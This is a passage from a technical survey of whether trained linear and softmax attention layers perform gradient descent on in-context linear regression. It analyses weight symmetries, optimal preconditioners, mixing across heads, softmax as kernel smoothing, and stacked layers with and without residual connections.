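The trained layer, the construction and their average also had the same loss on prompts unlike those in training. von Oswald and colleagues stretched the range of the inputs, scaled the hidden weights, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. Stretching the inputs adds little evidence. Every term of a linear layer's prediction is a product of three token entries, two from an example and one from the test token. If all inputs double, the noiseless labels also double, but the prediction of any such layer grows by a factor of eight. Two layers that agree on the original range must therefore agree on every wider one. Both also predict poorly on wider ranges, because the learning rate suits only the original range. Once the inputs are stretched by more than $\sqrt 2$, the gradient step does worse than predicting zero.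 Scaling the hidden weights is a better test because it changes the labels but not the inputs, which exposes any term in which the labels appear twice or not at all.

### Which weights the task determines

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write the prediction in terms of the only weights that affect it, the last row of $W_{PV}$ and the columns of $W_{KQ}$ that multiply the test input. Call the row $(u^\top, b)$, where $b$ multiplies an example's label, and call the columns $B$ in the input rows and $c^\top$ in the label row. The prediction, before any sign reversal, is then

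$$\Big[\,u^\top S B \;+\; b\,t\,c^\top \;+\; r^\top\big(bB + u c^\top\big)\Big]\,x_{\text{test}},\qquad S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top,\quad r=\sum_i y_ix_i,\quad t=\sum_i y_i^2.$$

The construction has $u = 0$, $c = 0$, $B = I$ and $b = -\eta/N$, which leaves only $b\,r^\top x_{\text{test}}$.

Other work relies on the same reduction. The theory in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a comparison of optimizers, replaces each head's value matrix with a single number. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) notes that only some entries of its weight matrix matter.

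The remaining $121$ of the products' $242$ entries are idle, so the loss does not constrain them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett set them to zero. von Oswald and colleagues left them free, yet their plots of the complete products show what they call a perfect resemblance to the construction, where every idle entry is zero.

The likely reason is that the initial weights were small. The rows of $P$ that write into the input positions receive no gradient, and neither does the column of $W_Q$ that multiplies the test token's label. Adam does not move a weight whose gradient is always zero, and training included no penalty on the weights, so these entries keep their initial size of about 0.002. The other factors in the products grow to around one during training, so the idle entries of the products end up at a few thousandths, too small to see in a plot. If the initial entries had been near one, the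 same plots would have shown random numbers in half the positions, with no effect on any prediction. The zeros in $u$ and $c$, by contrast, are a result of training.

One of the tests does depend on the idle weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer for a single application, then applied it repeatedly, up to 50 times. From the second application on, the result depends on what the layer did to the examples. The label column of $W_{KQ}$ affects their scores because their labels are nonzero, and the input rows of $W_{PV}$ change their inputs. A layer with the same one-step predictions but large idle weights could therefore fail this test. The trained layer passed, with a loss curve that matched gradient descent's when both took steps of 0.75 times the learned size.

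Without damping, the trained layer and gradient descent both diverged quickly over repeated steps. The learning rate that is best for one step can be too large for many. In the scalar example, each step multiplies the distance from the best weight by $1 - 2.5\eta$, where $2.5$ is the mean squared input. A rate of $0.2$ halves the distance, but a rate above $0.8$ makes it grow. The rate in the experiment suited the average prompt but was too high for prompts with unusually large inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues tried several damping factors and found gradient descent slightly more robust than the trained layer, so the two are not quite interchangeable over repeated steps.

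### What the best layer computes

An experiment with a few seeds cannot rule out other weights that would do equally well. The theorem of Mahankali and colleagues on the plain gradient step covers every layer that reaches the lowest possible loss, but Ahn and colleagues describe only one set of optimal weights and its rescalings.

Mahankali and colleagues use the fact that a hidden weight vector $w$ is as likely as $-w$. Replacing $w$ with $-w$ flips the sign of every label, the correct answer and $r$, but leaves $S$ and $t$ unchanged. The terms $u^\top SB$ and $b\,t\,c^\top$ are therefore uncorrelated with the answer and can only add error. Without them, the prediction is $r^\top M x_{\text{test}}$, where $M = bB + uc^\top$. Because a Gaussian with equal variances is unchanged by rotation, the best $M$ must be a multiple of the identity.

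The theorem is about functions, but in two or more dimensions it also determines the active weights up to the factor $\lambda$ and the learning rate. At the minimum, $u^\top SB + b\,t\,c^\top$ must vanish on every prompt. For fixed inputs, $t$ changes with the hidden weights and $S$ does not, so $bc = 0$. If $b$ were zero, $M$ would equal $uc^\top$, a matrix of rank one, which cannot be a nonzero multiple of the identity. So $c = 0$ and $B = M/b$. Since $B$ is therefore invertible and $u^\top SB = 0$ on every prompt, $u = 0$. The active weights of an optimal layer then match the construction, up to the two factors above. With scalar inputs, the argument fails at the rank-one step, and the optimal layers include the swapped one, in which inputs and labels exchange roles.

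Mahankali and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs. The experiment used uniform inputs, which lack full rotational symmetry, but a weaker symmetry is enough. The uniform distribution stays the same if we reverse the sign of one input coordinate or swap two coordinates. The sign reversals force the best $M$ to be diagonal, and the swaps force its diagonal entries to be equal. The conclusion therefore also holds for uniform inputs, with a slightly different learning rate. For unit-variance Gaussian inputs, the formula of Ahn and colleagues gives $n/(n+d+1)$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. With ten examples in ten dimensions, that is 48%, compared with the 51% mentioned above for uniform inputs.

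When the variances differ, no symmetry makes the diagonal entries equal. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance in direction $i$ and $m_i$ the step size that the layer uses there. For Gaussian inputs and hidden weights with unit variance in all directions, the mean squared error is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\big(1 - 2\lambda_i m_i + \lambda_i\Gamma_i m_i^2\big),\qquad \Gamma_i = \Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\lambda_i + \frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k .$$

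The minimum lies at $m_i = 1/\Gamma_i$, the step size that Ahn and colleagues found. If every prompt reproduced the variances exactly, $\Gamma_i$ would equal $\lambda_i$ and the best step would reach the hidden weights. With few examples, the variances within a prompt fluctuate and a full step often overshoots, so the extra terms in $\Gamma_i$ shorten the best step. Ahn and colleagues compare the last term to a regularizer that matters most when there are few examples and the inputs vary a lot.

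The preconditioner also depends on the distribution of the hidden weights. Mahankali and colleagues give the hidden weights covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ when the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, so the weights vary less in directions where the inputs vary more. The best preconditioner is then exactly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. For input variances of $4$ and $1$, the step sizes are in the ratio $1$ to $4$. In the setting of Ahn and colleagues, with ten examples, the ratio is about $1$ to $3$. An experimenter who expects the inverse covariance in both settings would mistake the ratio of $1$ to $3$ for a failure of the theory.

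Although the loss is not convex, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that gradient flow reaches this minimum, and they give the limit explicitly. With $\Gamma$ the matrix that has the values $\Gamma_i$ in the respective directions,

$$b = \big[\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma^{-2})\big]^{1/4},\qquad B = \big[\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma^{-2})\big]^{-1/4}\,\Gamma^{-1},\qquad u = c = 0.$$

For variances of $4$ and $1$ and ten examples, $b$ is $0.81$ and $B$ has the entries $0.25$ and $0.77$. Multiplying these entries by $b$ gives the step sizes $0.20$ and $0.63$. The fourth roots pick out one member of the family related by $\lambda$ because gradient flow preserves the difference between $b^2$ and the sum of the squared entries of $B$, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett start with that difference at zero. Starting with a different value would lead to a different $\lambda$ but the same function.

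Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also start with $u = 0$ and $c = 0$. The gradient of the loss with respect to both is zero there, so training never changes them, and much of the construction's pattern is in place before training begins. The theorem also requires a small enough initial scale (below about $0.55$ for ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs of unit variance), and they leave other random starts to future work. Von Oswald and colleagues provide experimental evidence for a start the theorem does not cover. They began with small random numbers in every position and trained with Adam, and $u$ and $c$ still shrank to zero.

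### Not every matrix is a preconditioner

A layer with $u = c = 0$ predicts $r^\top(bB)\,x_{\text{test}}$ for whatever matrix $B$ it has learned. Ahn and colleagues show that such a layer performs the update

$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla R(w),$$

where $R$ is half the mean squared error on the prompt and $A$ corresponds to the transpose of $bB$, up to sign and a factor of $n$. Their lemma places no condition on $A$. Taken literally, it makes every layer with this pattern of zeros an instance of preconditioned gradient descent, including layers that make the fit worse.

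The name is meaningful only if $A$ is symmetric and positive definite ($g^\top A g > 0$ for every nonzero vector $g$). A small step $-A g$ from a point with gradient $g$ changes the loss by about $-g^\top A g$, so positive definiteness guarantees that the loss falls. If $A$ is also symmetric, the update is ordinary gradient descent after the linear change of coordinates $w = A^{1/2}z$, and no such coordinates exist if it isn't.

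Suppose the inputs in a two-dimensional prompt have unit variance and no correlation, and the hidden weights are $(1, 0)$. Starting from zero, the loss is $\tfrac12$ and plain gradient descent moves towards $(1,0)$. If $A$ is $\eta$ times a rotation by a right angle, the step leads to $(0, \eta)$ and the loss rises to $\tfrac12(1+\eta^2)$. If $A$ is $\eta$ times the diagonal matrix with entries $1$ and $-1$, which is symmetric but indefinite, the step still moves towards $(1,0)$. But if the hidden weights are $(0,1)$, the step moves away from them and the loss rises to $\tfrac12(1+\eta)^2$. Both layers combine the examples' labels and inputs into the same $r$ as gradient descent, but neither reduces the loss on every prompt.

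The test should use the product $bB$, with the sign convention of the read-out, because $\lambda = -1$ reverses the signs of both $b$ and $B$, and inspecting $B$ alone would then make a correct layer look like one that performs gradient ascent. Training noise will always leave a slight asymmetry in a real layer, which is harmless if it shrinks as training continues. Positive definiteness is only a minimum requirement, since a layer with the step sizes $0.63$ and $0.20$ swapped would pass as preconditioned gradient descent and still be far from the optimum. When the distribution of prompts is known, the theorems predict the matrix itself.

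### Merged and separate key and query weights

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett train $W_{KQ}$ as a single matrix, whereas in a real layer the optimizer adjusts $W_K$ and $W_Q$ separately. If keys have at least as many dimensions as the inputs, both versions can represent the same functions and have the same minimum, but they approach it differently. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed gradient descent for both versions of linear attention with several heads. They found two fixed points, where training would stand still, with merged weights and exponentially many with separate weights. In the separate version, training moves from one saddle to the next, where a saddle is a fixed point from which the loss can still fall in some directions. A layer may therefore acquire in-context learning abruptly or progressively, depending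 on the parametrization.

A simplified model that keeps only the step sizes $m_i$ from the error formula above shows where the additional fixed points come from. With merged weights, $m_i = bB_i$, where $B_i$ is a diagonal entry of $B$. When $b$ is nonzero, the gradient with respect to each $B_i$ is nonzero until $m_i$ reaches its best value. Training can therefore stop only where the layer predicts zero or is optimal.

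With separate weights, $m_i = b\,k_iq_i$, where $k_i$ comes from the key matrix and $q_i$ from the query matrix. The gradient for $k_i$ is proportional to $q_i$, and the gradient for $q_i$ to $k_i$. If both are zero, neither changes, however well the layer has learned the other directions. The learned directions can be any subset of the $d$ directions, so there are $2^d$ possibilities, or $1{,}024$ for ten dimensions.

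For variances of $4$ and $1$ with ten examples, the squared error starts at $5$. When all weights are small, the gradient for a direction is proportional to the square of its variance, so the layer learns the first direction much faster, which brings the error down to $1.73$. With separate weights, $k_2$ and $q_2$ are still tiny at this stage. Each grows slowly until the other is larger, so the loss stays on a plateau before it falls to its minimum of $1.11$. With merged weights, $b$ is already large, so the layer learns the second direction without this delay. An experimenter who stopped training on the plateau would find step sizes of $0.20$ and nearly $0$, which is a gradient step in one direction only, and might conclude that the layer had learned a different algorithm.

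von Oswald and colleagues, who trained the matrices separately, saw long stretches without progress in some of ten runs, followed by a sudden drop to the loss of gradient descent. This is how a layer would behave if it started close to the fixed point at zero. A second head removed the delays.

*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) acknowledges that merged and separate weights can follow markedly different trajectories, but uses merged weights. This seems harmless for statements about the minimum. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) tested it by training both versions on a fixed set of tasks. With many tasks, both ended with a similar diagonal structure, which is the optimal one. With fewer tasks than the square of the input dimension, the separate version ended with lower error on new tasks. So when training data is limited, the parametrization can affect the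 result of training as well as its trajectory.

von Oswald and colleagues saw the match with the construction disappear too when they trained on a small fixed set of prompts. With very few, such as 128, or about one for each of the 121 active weights, their layer did not align with gradient descent. With more than 2,048 the alignment was almost perfect again. Their result therefore belongs to training on practically unlimited tasks.

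### Inputs and labels in one token

This all assumes that each token contains both an input and its label. Language models do not receive their examples this way, but a single linear layer needs this format. Suppose inputs and labels occupy alternate tokens, $(x_i, 0)$ and $(0, y_i)$. The layer multiplies entries of the same example token, so it can still form $S$ and $t$, but not the products $y_ix_i$ that make up $r$. The prediction reduces to $u^\top SB + b\,t\,c^\top$, applied to the test input. By the sign argument above, this prediction is unrelated to the correct answer, so the best such layer always predicts zero. Mahankali and colleagues also put each pair into one token, and explain that separate tokens would add attention scores between inputs and labels.

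When inputs and labels are in separate tokens, a preceding layer can copy each label into the token of its input. von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on alternating input and label tokens. After about ten times as much training, it reached the loss of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token, which is consistent with the first layer copying labels and the second taking the gradient step. They could not get this to work with linear attention in both layers and had to add a softmax to the first.

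*How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) studies autoregressive prediction, where each element of a sequence $s_1, s_2, \dots$ is the label for the one before it. A gradient step for the model $s_{i+1} = Ws_i$ needs the products $s_{i+1}s_i^\top$. One linear layer can form these products if each token holds two consecutive elements, and the construction then works as before. With a single element per token, the layer can form only $s_is_i^\top$.

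## What do several heads and softmax add to the ambiguity?

A layer with several heads adds up their outputs, and many different sets of heads can produce the same sum. In theory, softmax rules out most of this ambiguity. In practice, some of it can remain approximately, because softmax layers trained on linear regression can end up with small attention scores, for which softmax is nearly linear.

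### Splitting a head

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe the simplest case, in which two heads replace one. Both heads keep the original key-query product $W_{KQ}$, and their value-output products are $\alpha W_{PV}$ and $(1-\alpha)W_{PV}$. This works for any real number $\alpha$, with or without softmax, because both heads have the original attention weights, so their outputs are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ times the original output and add up to it.

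In the running example, with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and the test input $0.5$, the construction predicts $0.4$. Splitting it with $\alpha = 3$ gives one head that predicts $1.2$ and another that predicts $-0.8$, which could be described as the first overshooting and the second correcting it. Splitting it with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives two identical heads that each take half a step. The layer computes the same function either way, so its function doesn't determine which description is right or how many heads it has.

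Theus and colleagues wanted to align the weights of independently trained networks, including small GPT-2 language models, so that they could average the networks. Their weight-matching procedure compares the two products of each head and pairs the heads one to one. It would therefore not match a head in one network to two heads that split the same computation in another.

### Mixing linear heads

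Without softmax, the layer adds to token $j$ the sum

$$\sum_h W_{PV}^{(h)}\,G\,W_{KQ}^{(h)}\,e_j,\qquad G=\sum_i e_ie_i^\top ,$$

where $h$ numbers the heads. All heads share the same matrix $G$, so their products can be mixed. Choose any invertible matrix $T$ with one row and one column per head, and set

$$\widetilde W_{PV}^{(h)}=\sum_g T_{gh}\,W_{PV}^{(g)},\qquad \widetilde W_{KQ}^{(h)}=\sum_g (T^{-1})_{hg}\,W_{KQ}^{(g)} .$$

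In the new sum, the term $W_{PV}^{(g)}G\,W_{KQ}^{(g')}$ has the coefficient $(TT^{-1})_{gg'}$, which is one if $g=g'$ and zero otherwise, so the output stays the same. With one head, $T$ is a number and the mixing reduces to the rescaling by $\lambda$. With $H$ heads, $T$ has $H^2$ free entries, whereas rescaling each head separately would give only $H$ free parameters.

Take a layer whose first head is the construction for the running example. Its second head scores example $i$ by $y_ix_{\text{test}}$ but has a value-output product of zero, so it contributes nothing. Mixing them with

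$$T=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

gives two active heads with

$$\widetilde W_{KQ}^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \widetilde W_{KQ}^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \widetilde W_{PV}^{(1)}=\widetilde W_{PV}^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

They score an example by $(x_i+y_i)\,x_{\text{test}}$ and $(x_i-y_i)\,x_{\text{test}}$.

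| | Scores of the two examples | Contributions of the two examples | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1.5 and 2.5 | −0.1 and −0.15 | −0.525 |
| Second head | −0.5 and −0.5 | −0.1 and −0.15 | 0.125 |

The two heads' outputs add up to $-0.4$, so the layer still predicts $0.4$ after the sign reversal. Neither head performs a gradient step, because each head's output contains products of labels with labels, which cancel only when the outputs are added.

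Such terms do no harm at the minimum of the training loss either. The sign argument from the single-head case, which relies on a hidden weight vector $w$ being as likely as $-w$, also applies to the sum over heads. Extra linear heads therefore do not improve the best prediction, but they do loosen the conditions on the weights. A single optimal head in two or more dimensions needs $c=0$, where $c$ is the part of the key-query product that multiplies an example's label. Several heads only need $\sum_h b_hc_h=0$, where $b_h$ is the factor that head $h$ applies to labels. The two heads in the table meet this condition because $b$ is $-0.05$ for both and $c$ is $1$ for one and $-1$ for the other.

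The length of keys and values limits the mixing. A combination of two key-query products can have a rank as high as the sum of their ranks, but a head cannot represent a rank above the length of its keys. The square matrices that von Oswald and colleagues trained impose no such limit. In the usual design, where the heads divide the length of a token, the combination of two generic products has too high a rank for one head.

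But layers that perform a gradient step are not generic. If all heads have the same value-output product, the layer's output depends on their key-query products only through the sum. Suppose ten heads with one-dimensional keys perform a gradient step for ten-dimensional inputs. Their key-query products must add up to the identity matrix on the inputs, and any basis $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$ gives such a sum, because $I=\sum_k a_k\tilde a_k^\top$ for the dual basis $\tilde a_k$ (the rows of the inverse of the matrix with columns $a_k$). So even the input directions that each head handles are arbitrary.

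In this layer, both products of every head have rank one, so inputs and labels can swap roles in each head independently. With ten heads, this gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ layers with the same output for every choice of basis. The single-head construction for ten-dimensional inputs does not allow this swap.

### What softmax removes

The swap also shows that linear heads with different key-query products can cancel each other. For scalar inputs, the construction and its swapped version have the same output, so if we reverse the sign of one version's value-output product and put both in one layer, the layer outputs zero on every input. Tran and colleagues proved that active softmax heads with different key-query products cannot cancel. Mixing heads by $T$ therefore changes the function of a softmax layer unless $T$ only reorders them, and we can move part of a value-output product from one head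 to another only if the two share a key-query product.

How much the function changes depends on the size of the scores. If we apply softmax to the scores in the example above, the layer predicts $0.2622$ before mixing and $0.2616$ afterwards. A test input of $2.5$ instead of $0.5$ makes all scores five times as large, and the predictions become $0.292$ and $0.275$.

For small scores $s_i$, the exponential $e^{s_i}$ is close to $1+s_i$, so the softmax weight of example $i$ is close to $(1+s_i-\bar s)/N$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. A softmax head then outputs approximately

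$$W_{PV}\,\bar e \;+\; W_{PV}\Big[\frac1N\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)(e_i-\bar e)^\top\Big]W_{KQ}\,e_j ,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the example tokens. The second term is the output of a linear head on centred tokens, so linear mixing is approximately possible again as long as it leaves the sum of the value-output products unchanged.

In regression, the first term adds a multiple of the average label to every prediction, regardless of the test input. One head cannot remove this term without also losing the second. Two heads with opposite value-output products can cancel the first term and keep the second, and their combined output then depends mainly on the difference between their key-query products. If the key-query products are opposite too, the quadratic terms of the expansion also cancel, and the remaining error is cubic in the scores. Rescaling by $\lambda$ is then nearly a symmetry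 of the pair, although softmax prevents it from being an exact one.

### The heads that training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues found signs of this cancellation in an appendix. They trained one softmax head on their regression task and could not match the loss of a gradient step, even after tuning the learning rate and the initialization. Adding a second head lowered the loss drastically and brought the sensitivities much closer to those of gradient descent, though the loss still did not match and the alignment was less precise than without softmax. They then multiplied each head's key-query product by the factor $b$ that the head applies to labels. The off-diagonal entries were nearly equal and opposite in the two heads, so adding the matrices gave an almost diagonal matrix, as in the construction. At small scores it is this sum that matters, but either matrix alone would look as if the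 head had failed to learn the construction.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied the softmax heads in more detail. They trained layers with one to four heads, starting from standard random weights, on prompts of 40 examples with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance $0.1$. In every trained head, the part of $W_{KQ}$ that acts on inputs was close to $\omega I$ for some number $\omega$, and the part of $W_{PV}$ that affects the prediction multiplied the label by a single number $\mu$. Within each head, $\omega$ and $\mu$ had the same sign.

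With one head, $\omega$ was about $0.52$ and $\mu$ about $1.42$. With two heads, the heads had opposite signs, with $\omega\approx\pm0.13$ and $\mu\approx\pm3.5$, and much smaller attention scores. In a trained layer of four heads, one was positive, two were negative and one had nearly zero weights. The two negative values of $\mu$ added up to that of the negative head in the two-head layer, so training had split that head in two. The function the layer computes does not determine how $\mu$ is divided between the two heads. He and colleagues attribute the idle head to the randomness of the optimization.

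They explain these patterns with an approximation of the loss, for layers that already have the form just described:

$$1+\sigma^2-2\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h+\Big(\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2+\frac{1+\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{g,h}\mu_g\mu_h\,e^{d\,\omega_g\omega_h}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $d$ the input dimension. The first term in the expansion of the exponential is $(\sum_h\mu_h)^2$, the loss from adding the average label to the prediction. It is smallest when the $\mu_h$ sum to zero. The term $-2\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h$ lowers the loss when $\mu_h$ and $\omega_h$ have the same sign within a head. The higher-order terms favour small $\omega_h$ of equal size, with $\mu_h$ large enough to keep the total step length. With the experiment's values, the formula gives a minimum loss of about $0.37$ for one head and $0.22$ for an opposite pair. Both figures include $0.1$ from label noise, which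 no method can predict.

The formula reaches its minimum only as the scores shrink to zero. Training stops before that point because the loss is nearly flat as they shrink. He and colleagues note that the final $\omega$ depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The total step length $2\mu\omega$ varies much less. In the trained two-head layer it was $0.887$, close to the theoretical optimum of $0.879$. When He and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions that are nearly linear around zero, $\omega$ ranged from $0.15$ to $0.37$ and $\mu$ from $1.7$ to $3.3$, but the step length stayed between $0.88$ and $1.01$.

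A head can be positive for one label and negative for another. He and colleagues also trained layers to predict two labels that depended on overlapping sets of inputs. With three heads, the pattern varied between runs, and one run produced such a head.

### Which gradient step an opposite pair computes

At small scores, an opposite pair with $\omega=\pm\gamma$ predicts approximately

$$\frac{2\mu\gamma}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_{\text{test}} .$$

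He and colleagues call this debiased gradient descent. It takes one step from zero on the squared error after subtracting the average input $\bar x$ from every example input, but not from the test input. In the running example, a debiased step with learning rate $0.2$ predicts $0.025$, whereas a plain step predicts $0.4$.

The centred and plain steps are hard to tell apart on the training prompts, because the inputs average to nearly zero. For Gaussian inputs, the best centred step on $N$ examples has the same average error as the best plain step on $N-1$. With 40 examples, this difference hardly matters. He and colleagues plotted error curves for the trained layers, the centred step and the plain step, and the curves coincide. With ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions, centring raises the error that remains after the best step from 52% to 55%. This may partly explain why the two softmax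 heads of von Oswald and colleagues fell slightly short of gradient descent.

Adding the same vector to all example inputs, without changing the labels, also separates the two steps immediately. With $W_{KQ}=\omega I$, every score of a head changes by the same amount, which softmax cancels, so the prediction stays the same for scores of any size. If the inputs in the running example move from $1$ and $2$ to $0$ and $1$, the plain step's prediction falls from $0.4$ to $0.15$, while the prediction of any softmax layer with this pattern does not change.

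Softmax layers do come closer to gradient descent than linear layers when the number of examples changes. A linear layer has the factor $1/N$ built into its weights, whereas softmax divides by the current number of examples. He et al. trained both kinds of layer on 40 examples and tested them on 10 to 100. Beyond 40, the softmax layers' error kept falling, while the linear layer's error rose.

For inputs with equal variances but correlated entries, a two-head layer learned a preconditioned version of the centred step. Its preconditioner was closer to the optimal matrix for 40 examples than to the inverse covariance of the inputs. He and colleagues conjecture that the learned preconditioner is close to this optimum, but have not proved that the two are equal.

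### One softmax head as kernel gradient descent

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, argue that even a single softmax head performs a kind of gradient descent. They used classification instead of regression. In their main experiments a prompt contains 100 points on the unit sphere in five dimensions, each labelled with the nearest of five hidden class vectors. A linear classifier with zero weights gives every class the same probability. One gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, then gives the test point $x_{\text{test}}$ the class scores

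$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{test}}),$$

up to a constant that is the same for all classes and has no effect. Here $y_i$ has a one in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Linear attention can compute this, and the linear layers that they trained closely matched such a step.

A kernel is a similarity function $k(x,x')$ that equals an inner product after some transformation of the inputs. Gradient descent on the transformed inputs gives the same formula with $k(x_i,x_{\text{test}})$ in place of the inner product. For unit vectors, the Gaussian kernel with width $s$ is

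$$e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2}=e^{-1/s^2}\,e^{x^\top x'/s^2},$$

which has the same exponential as softmax. The only remaining difference is the softmax denominator, and Dragutinović and colleagues interpret it as a learning rate that adapts to the context.

This stretches the idea of a learning rate, because the denominator also depends on the test point. Gradient descent updates a model before it sees the test point and then uses that model for every test point. Here two test points in the same prompt generally need different learning rates, so no single updated model produces both predictions. The formula with its denominator is also the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard kernel smoother. For inputs on a sphere, He and colleagues identify a single softmax head with exactly this estimator. They contrast it with the gradient descent of several heads, whereas the other paper calls the same arithmetic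 gradient descent.

The denominator affects the predictions. When Dragutinović and colleagues fitted a kernel gradient step with a constant learning rate, it was about as accurate as the trained softmax head but had a higher loss because its predictions were less confident. With the adaptive rate, two fitted constants were enough to reproduce the trained head's loss, entropy and probability of the correct class almost exactly on individual prompts.

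Not all of their training runs found this solution. In most runs, the head gave the largest weights to the examples nearest to the test point and copied their labels. In others, it gave the largest weights to the most distant examples and counted their labels as evidence against those classes. The latter corresponds to negative $\omega$ and $\mu$. He and colleagues likewise found that a single head in regression can have either sign.

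In regression, reversing both signs turns the prediction $f(x_{\text{test}})$ into $-f(-x_{\text{test}})$. The same operation leaves the correct answer $w^\top x_{\text{test}}$ unchanged, so both versions have exactly the same average loss if $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely as test inputs. They still compute different functions, since on the running example a head with $\omega=\mu=1$ predicts $2.62$ and one with $\omega=\mu=-1$ predicts $-2.38$.

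### Do these layers count as the construction?

Several linear heads can represent a gradient step, because all but one of them can be zero. No number of softmax heads can do so exactly if their keys and values come only from the examples. Each head outputs a weighted average of values, so for given examples the prediction stays within fixed bounds however large the test input is, while a gradient step's prediction grows without limit. Softmax heads can therefore only approximate a gradient step, and only on a limited range of inputs. He et al. show that $2H$ softmax heads can approximate $H$ linear heads in this way if the tokens average to roughly zero.

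The function claim holds for any number of linear heads at the minimum of the loss, but fails for a single softmax head in regression. For two or more softmax heads, it holds approximately if "gradient descent" means the centred step. If it means the plain step, the claim fails whenever the example inputs have a common offset.

Comparing weights can miss a real match or find a misleading one. A layer of mixed linear heads may compute exactly the same function as the construction even though no single head resembles it, so the comparison has to use a quantity that depends only on the sum over heads. A single softmax head is a kernel smoother, yet it passes the test that von Oswald and colleagues applied to linear layers. Its key-query product is a multiple of the identity on the inputs and its value-output product only passes on the label, so after rescaling by $\lambda$ it matches the construction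 up to the sign convention. But the rescaling is a symmetry of linear attention, not of softmax attention, so the match doesn't establish what function the softmax head computes.

For the steps claim, the only new intermediate results in these layers are the outputs of individual heads. With linear heads, mixing can change these outputs without changing the prediction. In the two-head softmax layer that He and colleagues trained, each head's output contains a term that a gradient step does not use, about $3.5$ times the average label, positive in one head and negative in the other.

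## What do several layers add to the ambiguity?

Each layer after the first works on tokens that the previous layer has revised, so two stacks of layers can compute the same function even if their corresponding layers differ. The stacks may represent the same intermediate results in different coordinates, which the next layer in each stack reads correctly, or they may compute different intermediate results and still reach the same prediction.

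### Changes that the next layer undoes

Henry and colleagues worked out the first possibility for stacks of linear self-attention layers with one head each. Their layers have no residual connections (also called skip connections). Number the layers by subscripts, let $C$ be any invertible matrix of the right size, and change the weights of two successive layers to

$$C\,W_{PV,1},\qquad C^{-\top}W_{KQ,2}\,C^{-1},\qquad W_{PV,2}\,C^{-1}.$$

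The first layer now outputs $Ce$ wherever it used to output $e$. In the second layer, the factors of $C$ cancel in both the scores and the values, so its output stays the same. The tokens between the layers carry the same information in a different basis.

To find out whether there are further symmetries, Henry and colleagues rewrote the network in terms of matrices in which the basis changes cancel. One is the product $L$ of all the value-output products. The others place each layer's key-query product between the value-output products of the layers before it, so that for the second layer

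$$M_2 = W_{PV,1}^\top\,W_{KQ,2}\,W_{PV,1},$$

while $M_1$ is simply $W_{KQ,1}$. Their Theorem 3.7 requires at least three tokens, a nonzero $L$, rank two or more for every $M_k$, and that no $M_k$ after the first equals minus its own transpose. The function then determines $L$ and all the $M_k$ up to rescaling. Getting from these matrices back to the weights takes a further assumption, which they call a bottleneck. All intermediate tokens must have the same length, the input and output tokens must be at least that long, and $L$ must have the full rank that this length allows.

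For almost all weights of such a network, this leaves three kinds of symmetry: an invertible matrix between the keys and queries of each layer, a rescaling for each layer, and a basis change between successive layers. The rescalings add nothing new, because they can all be produced by combining basis changes with the exchange of $\lambda$ within single layers. With tokens of eleven entries, two layers have $484$ entries in their four products. The basis change removes $121$ dimensions and the two values of $\lambda$ remove two more, which leaves $361$.

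Henry and colleagues conjecture that softmax removes only the rescalings. They tested this numerically on two-layer networks with three tokens, keys of length two and intermediate tokens of length three to ten. At random weights, they counted the independent directions in which a small change of weights alters the outputs on 250 random inputs, and the count agreed with the conjecture every time. Such a count would reveal a continuous family of symmetries that the conjecture missed, but not a finite set of alternative weights. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) still lists the identifiability of deep softmax attention as an open problem.

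### What residual connections change

The theorem does not cover stacked gradient descent. The network needs residual connections to take a second step. Without them, the construction outputs $(0, -\Delta W x_j)$ for token $j$. This output no longer contains the inputs, so all scores in the next layer are zero and so is its output.

These connections rule out the basis changes. Suppose that a layer adds $f(e)$ to each token $e$, and that we want to replace it with a layer whose output is $C$ times as large. The new layer would have to add

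$$f'(e) = (C-I)\,e + C f(e).$$

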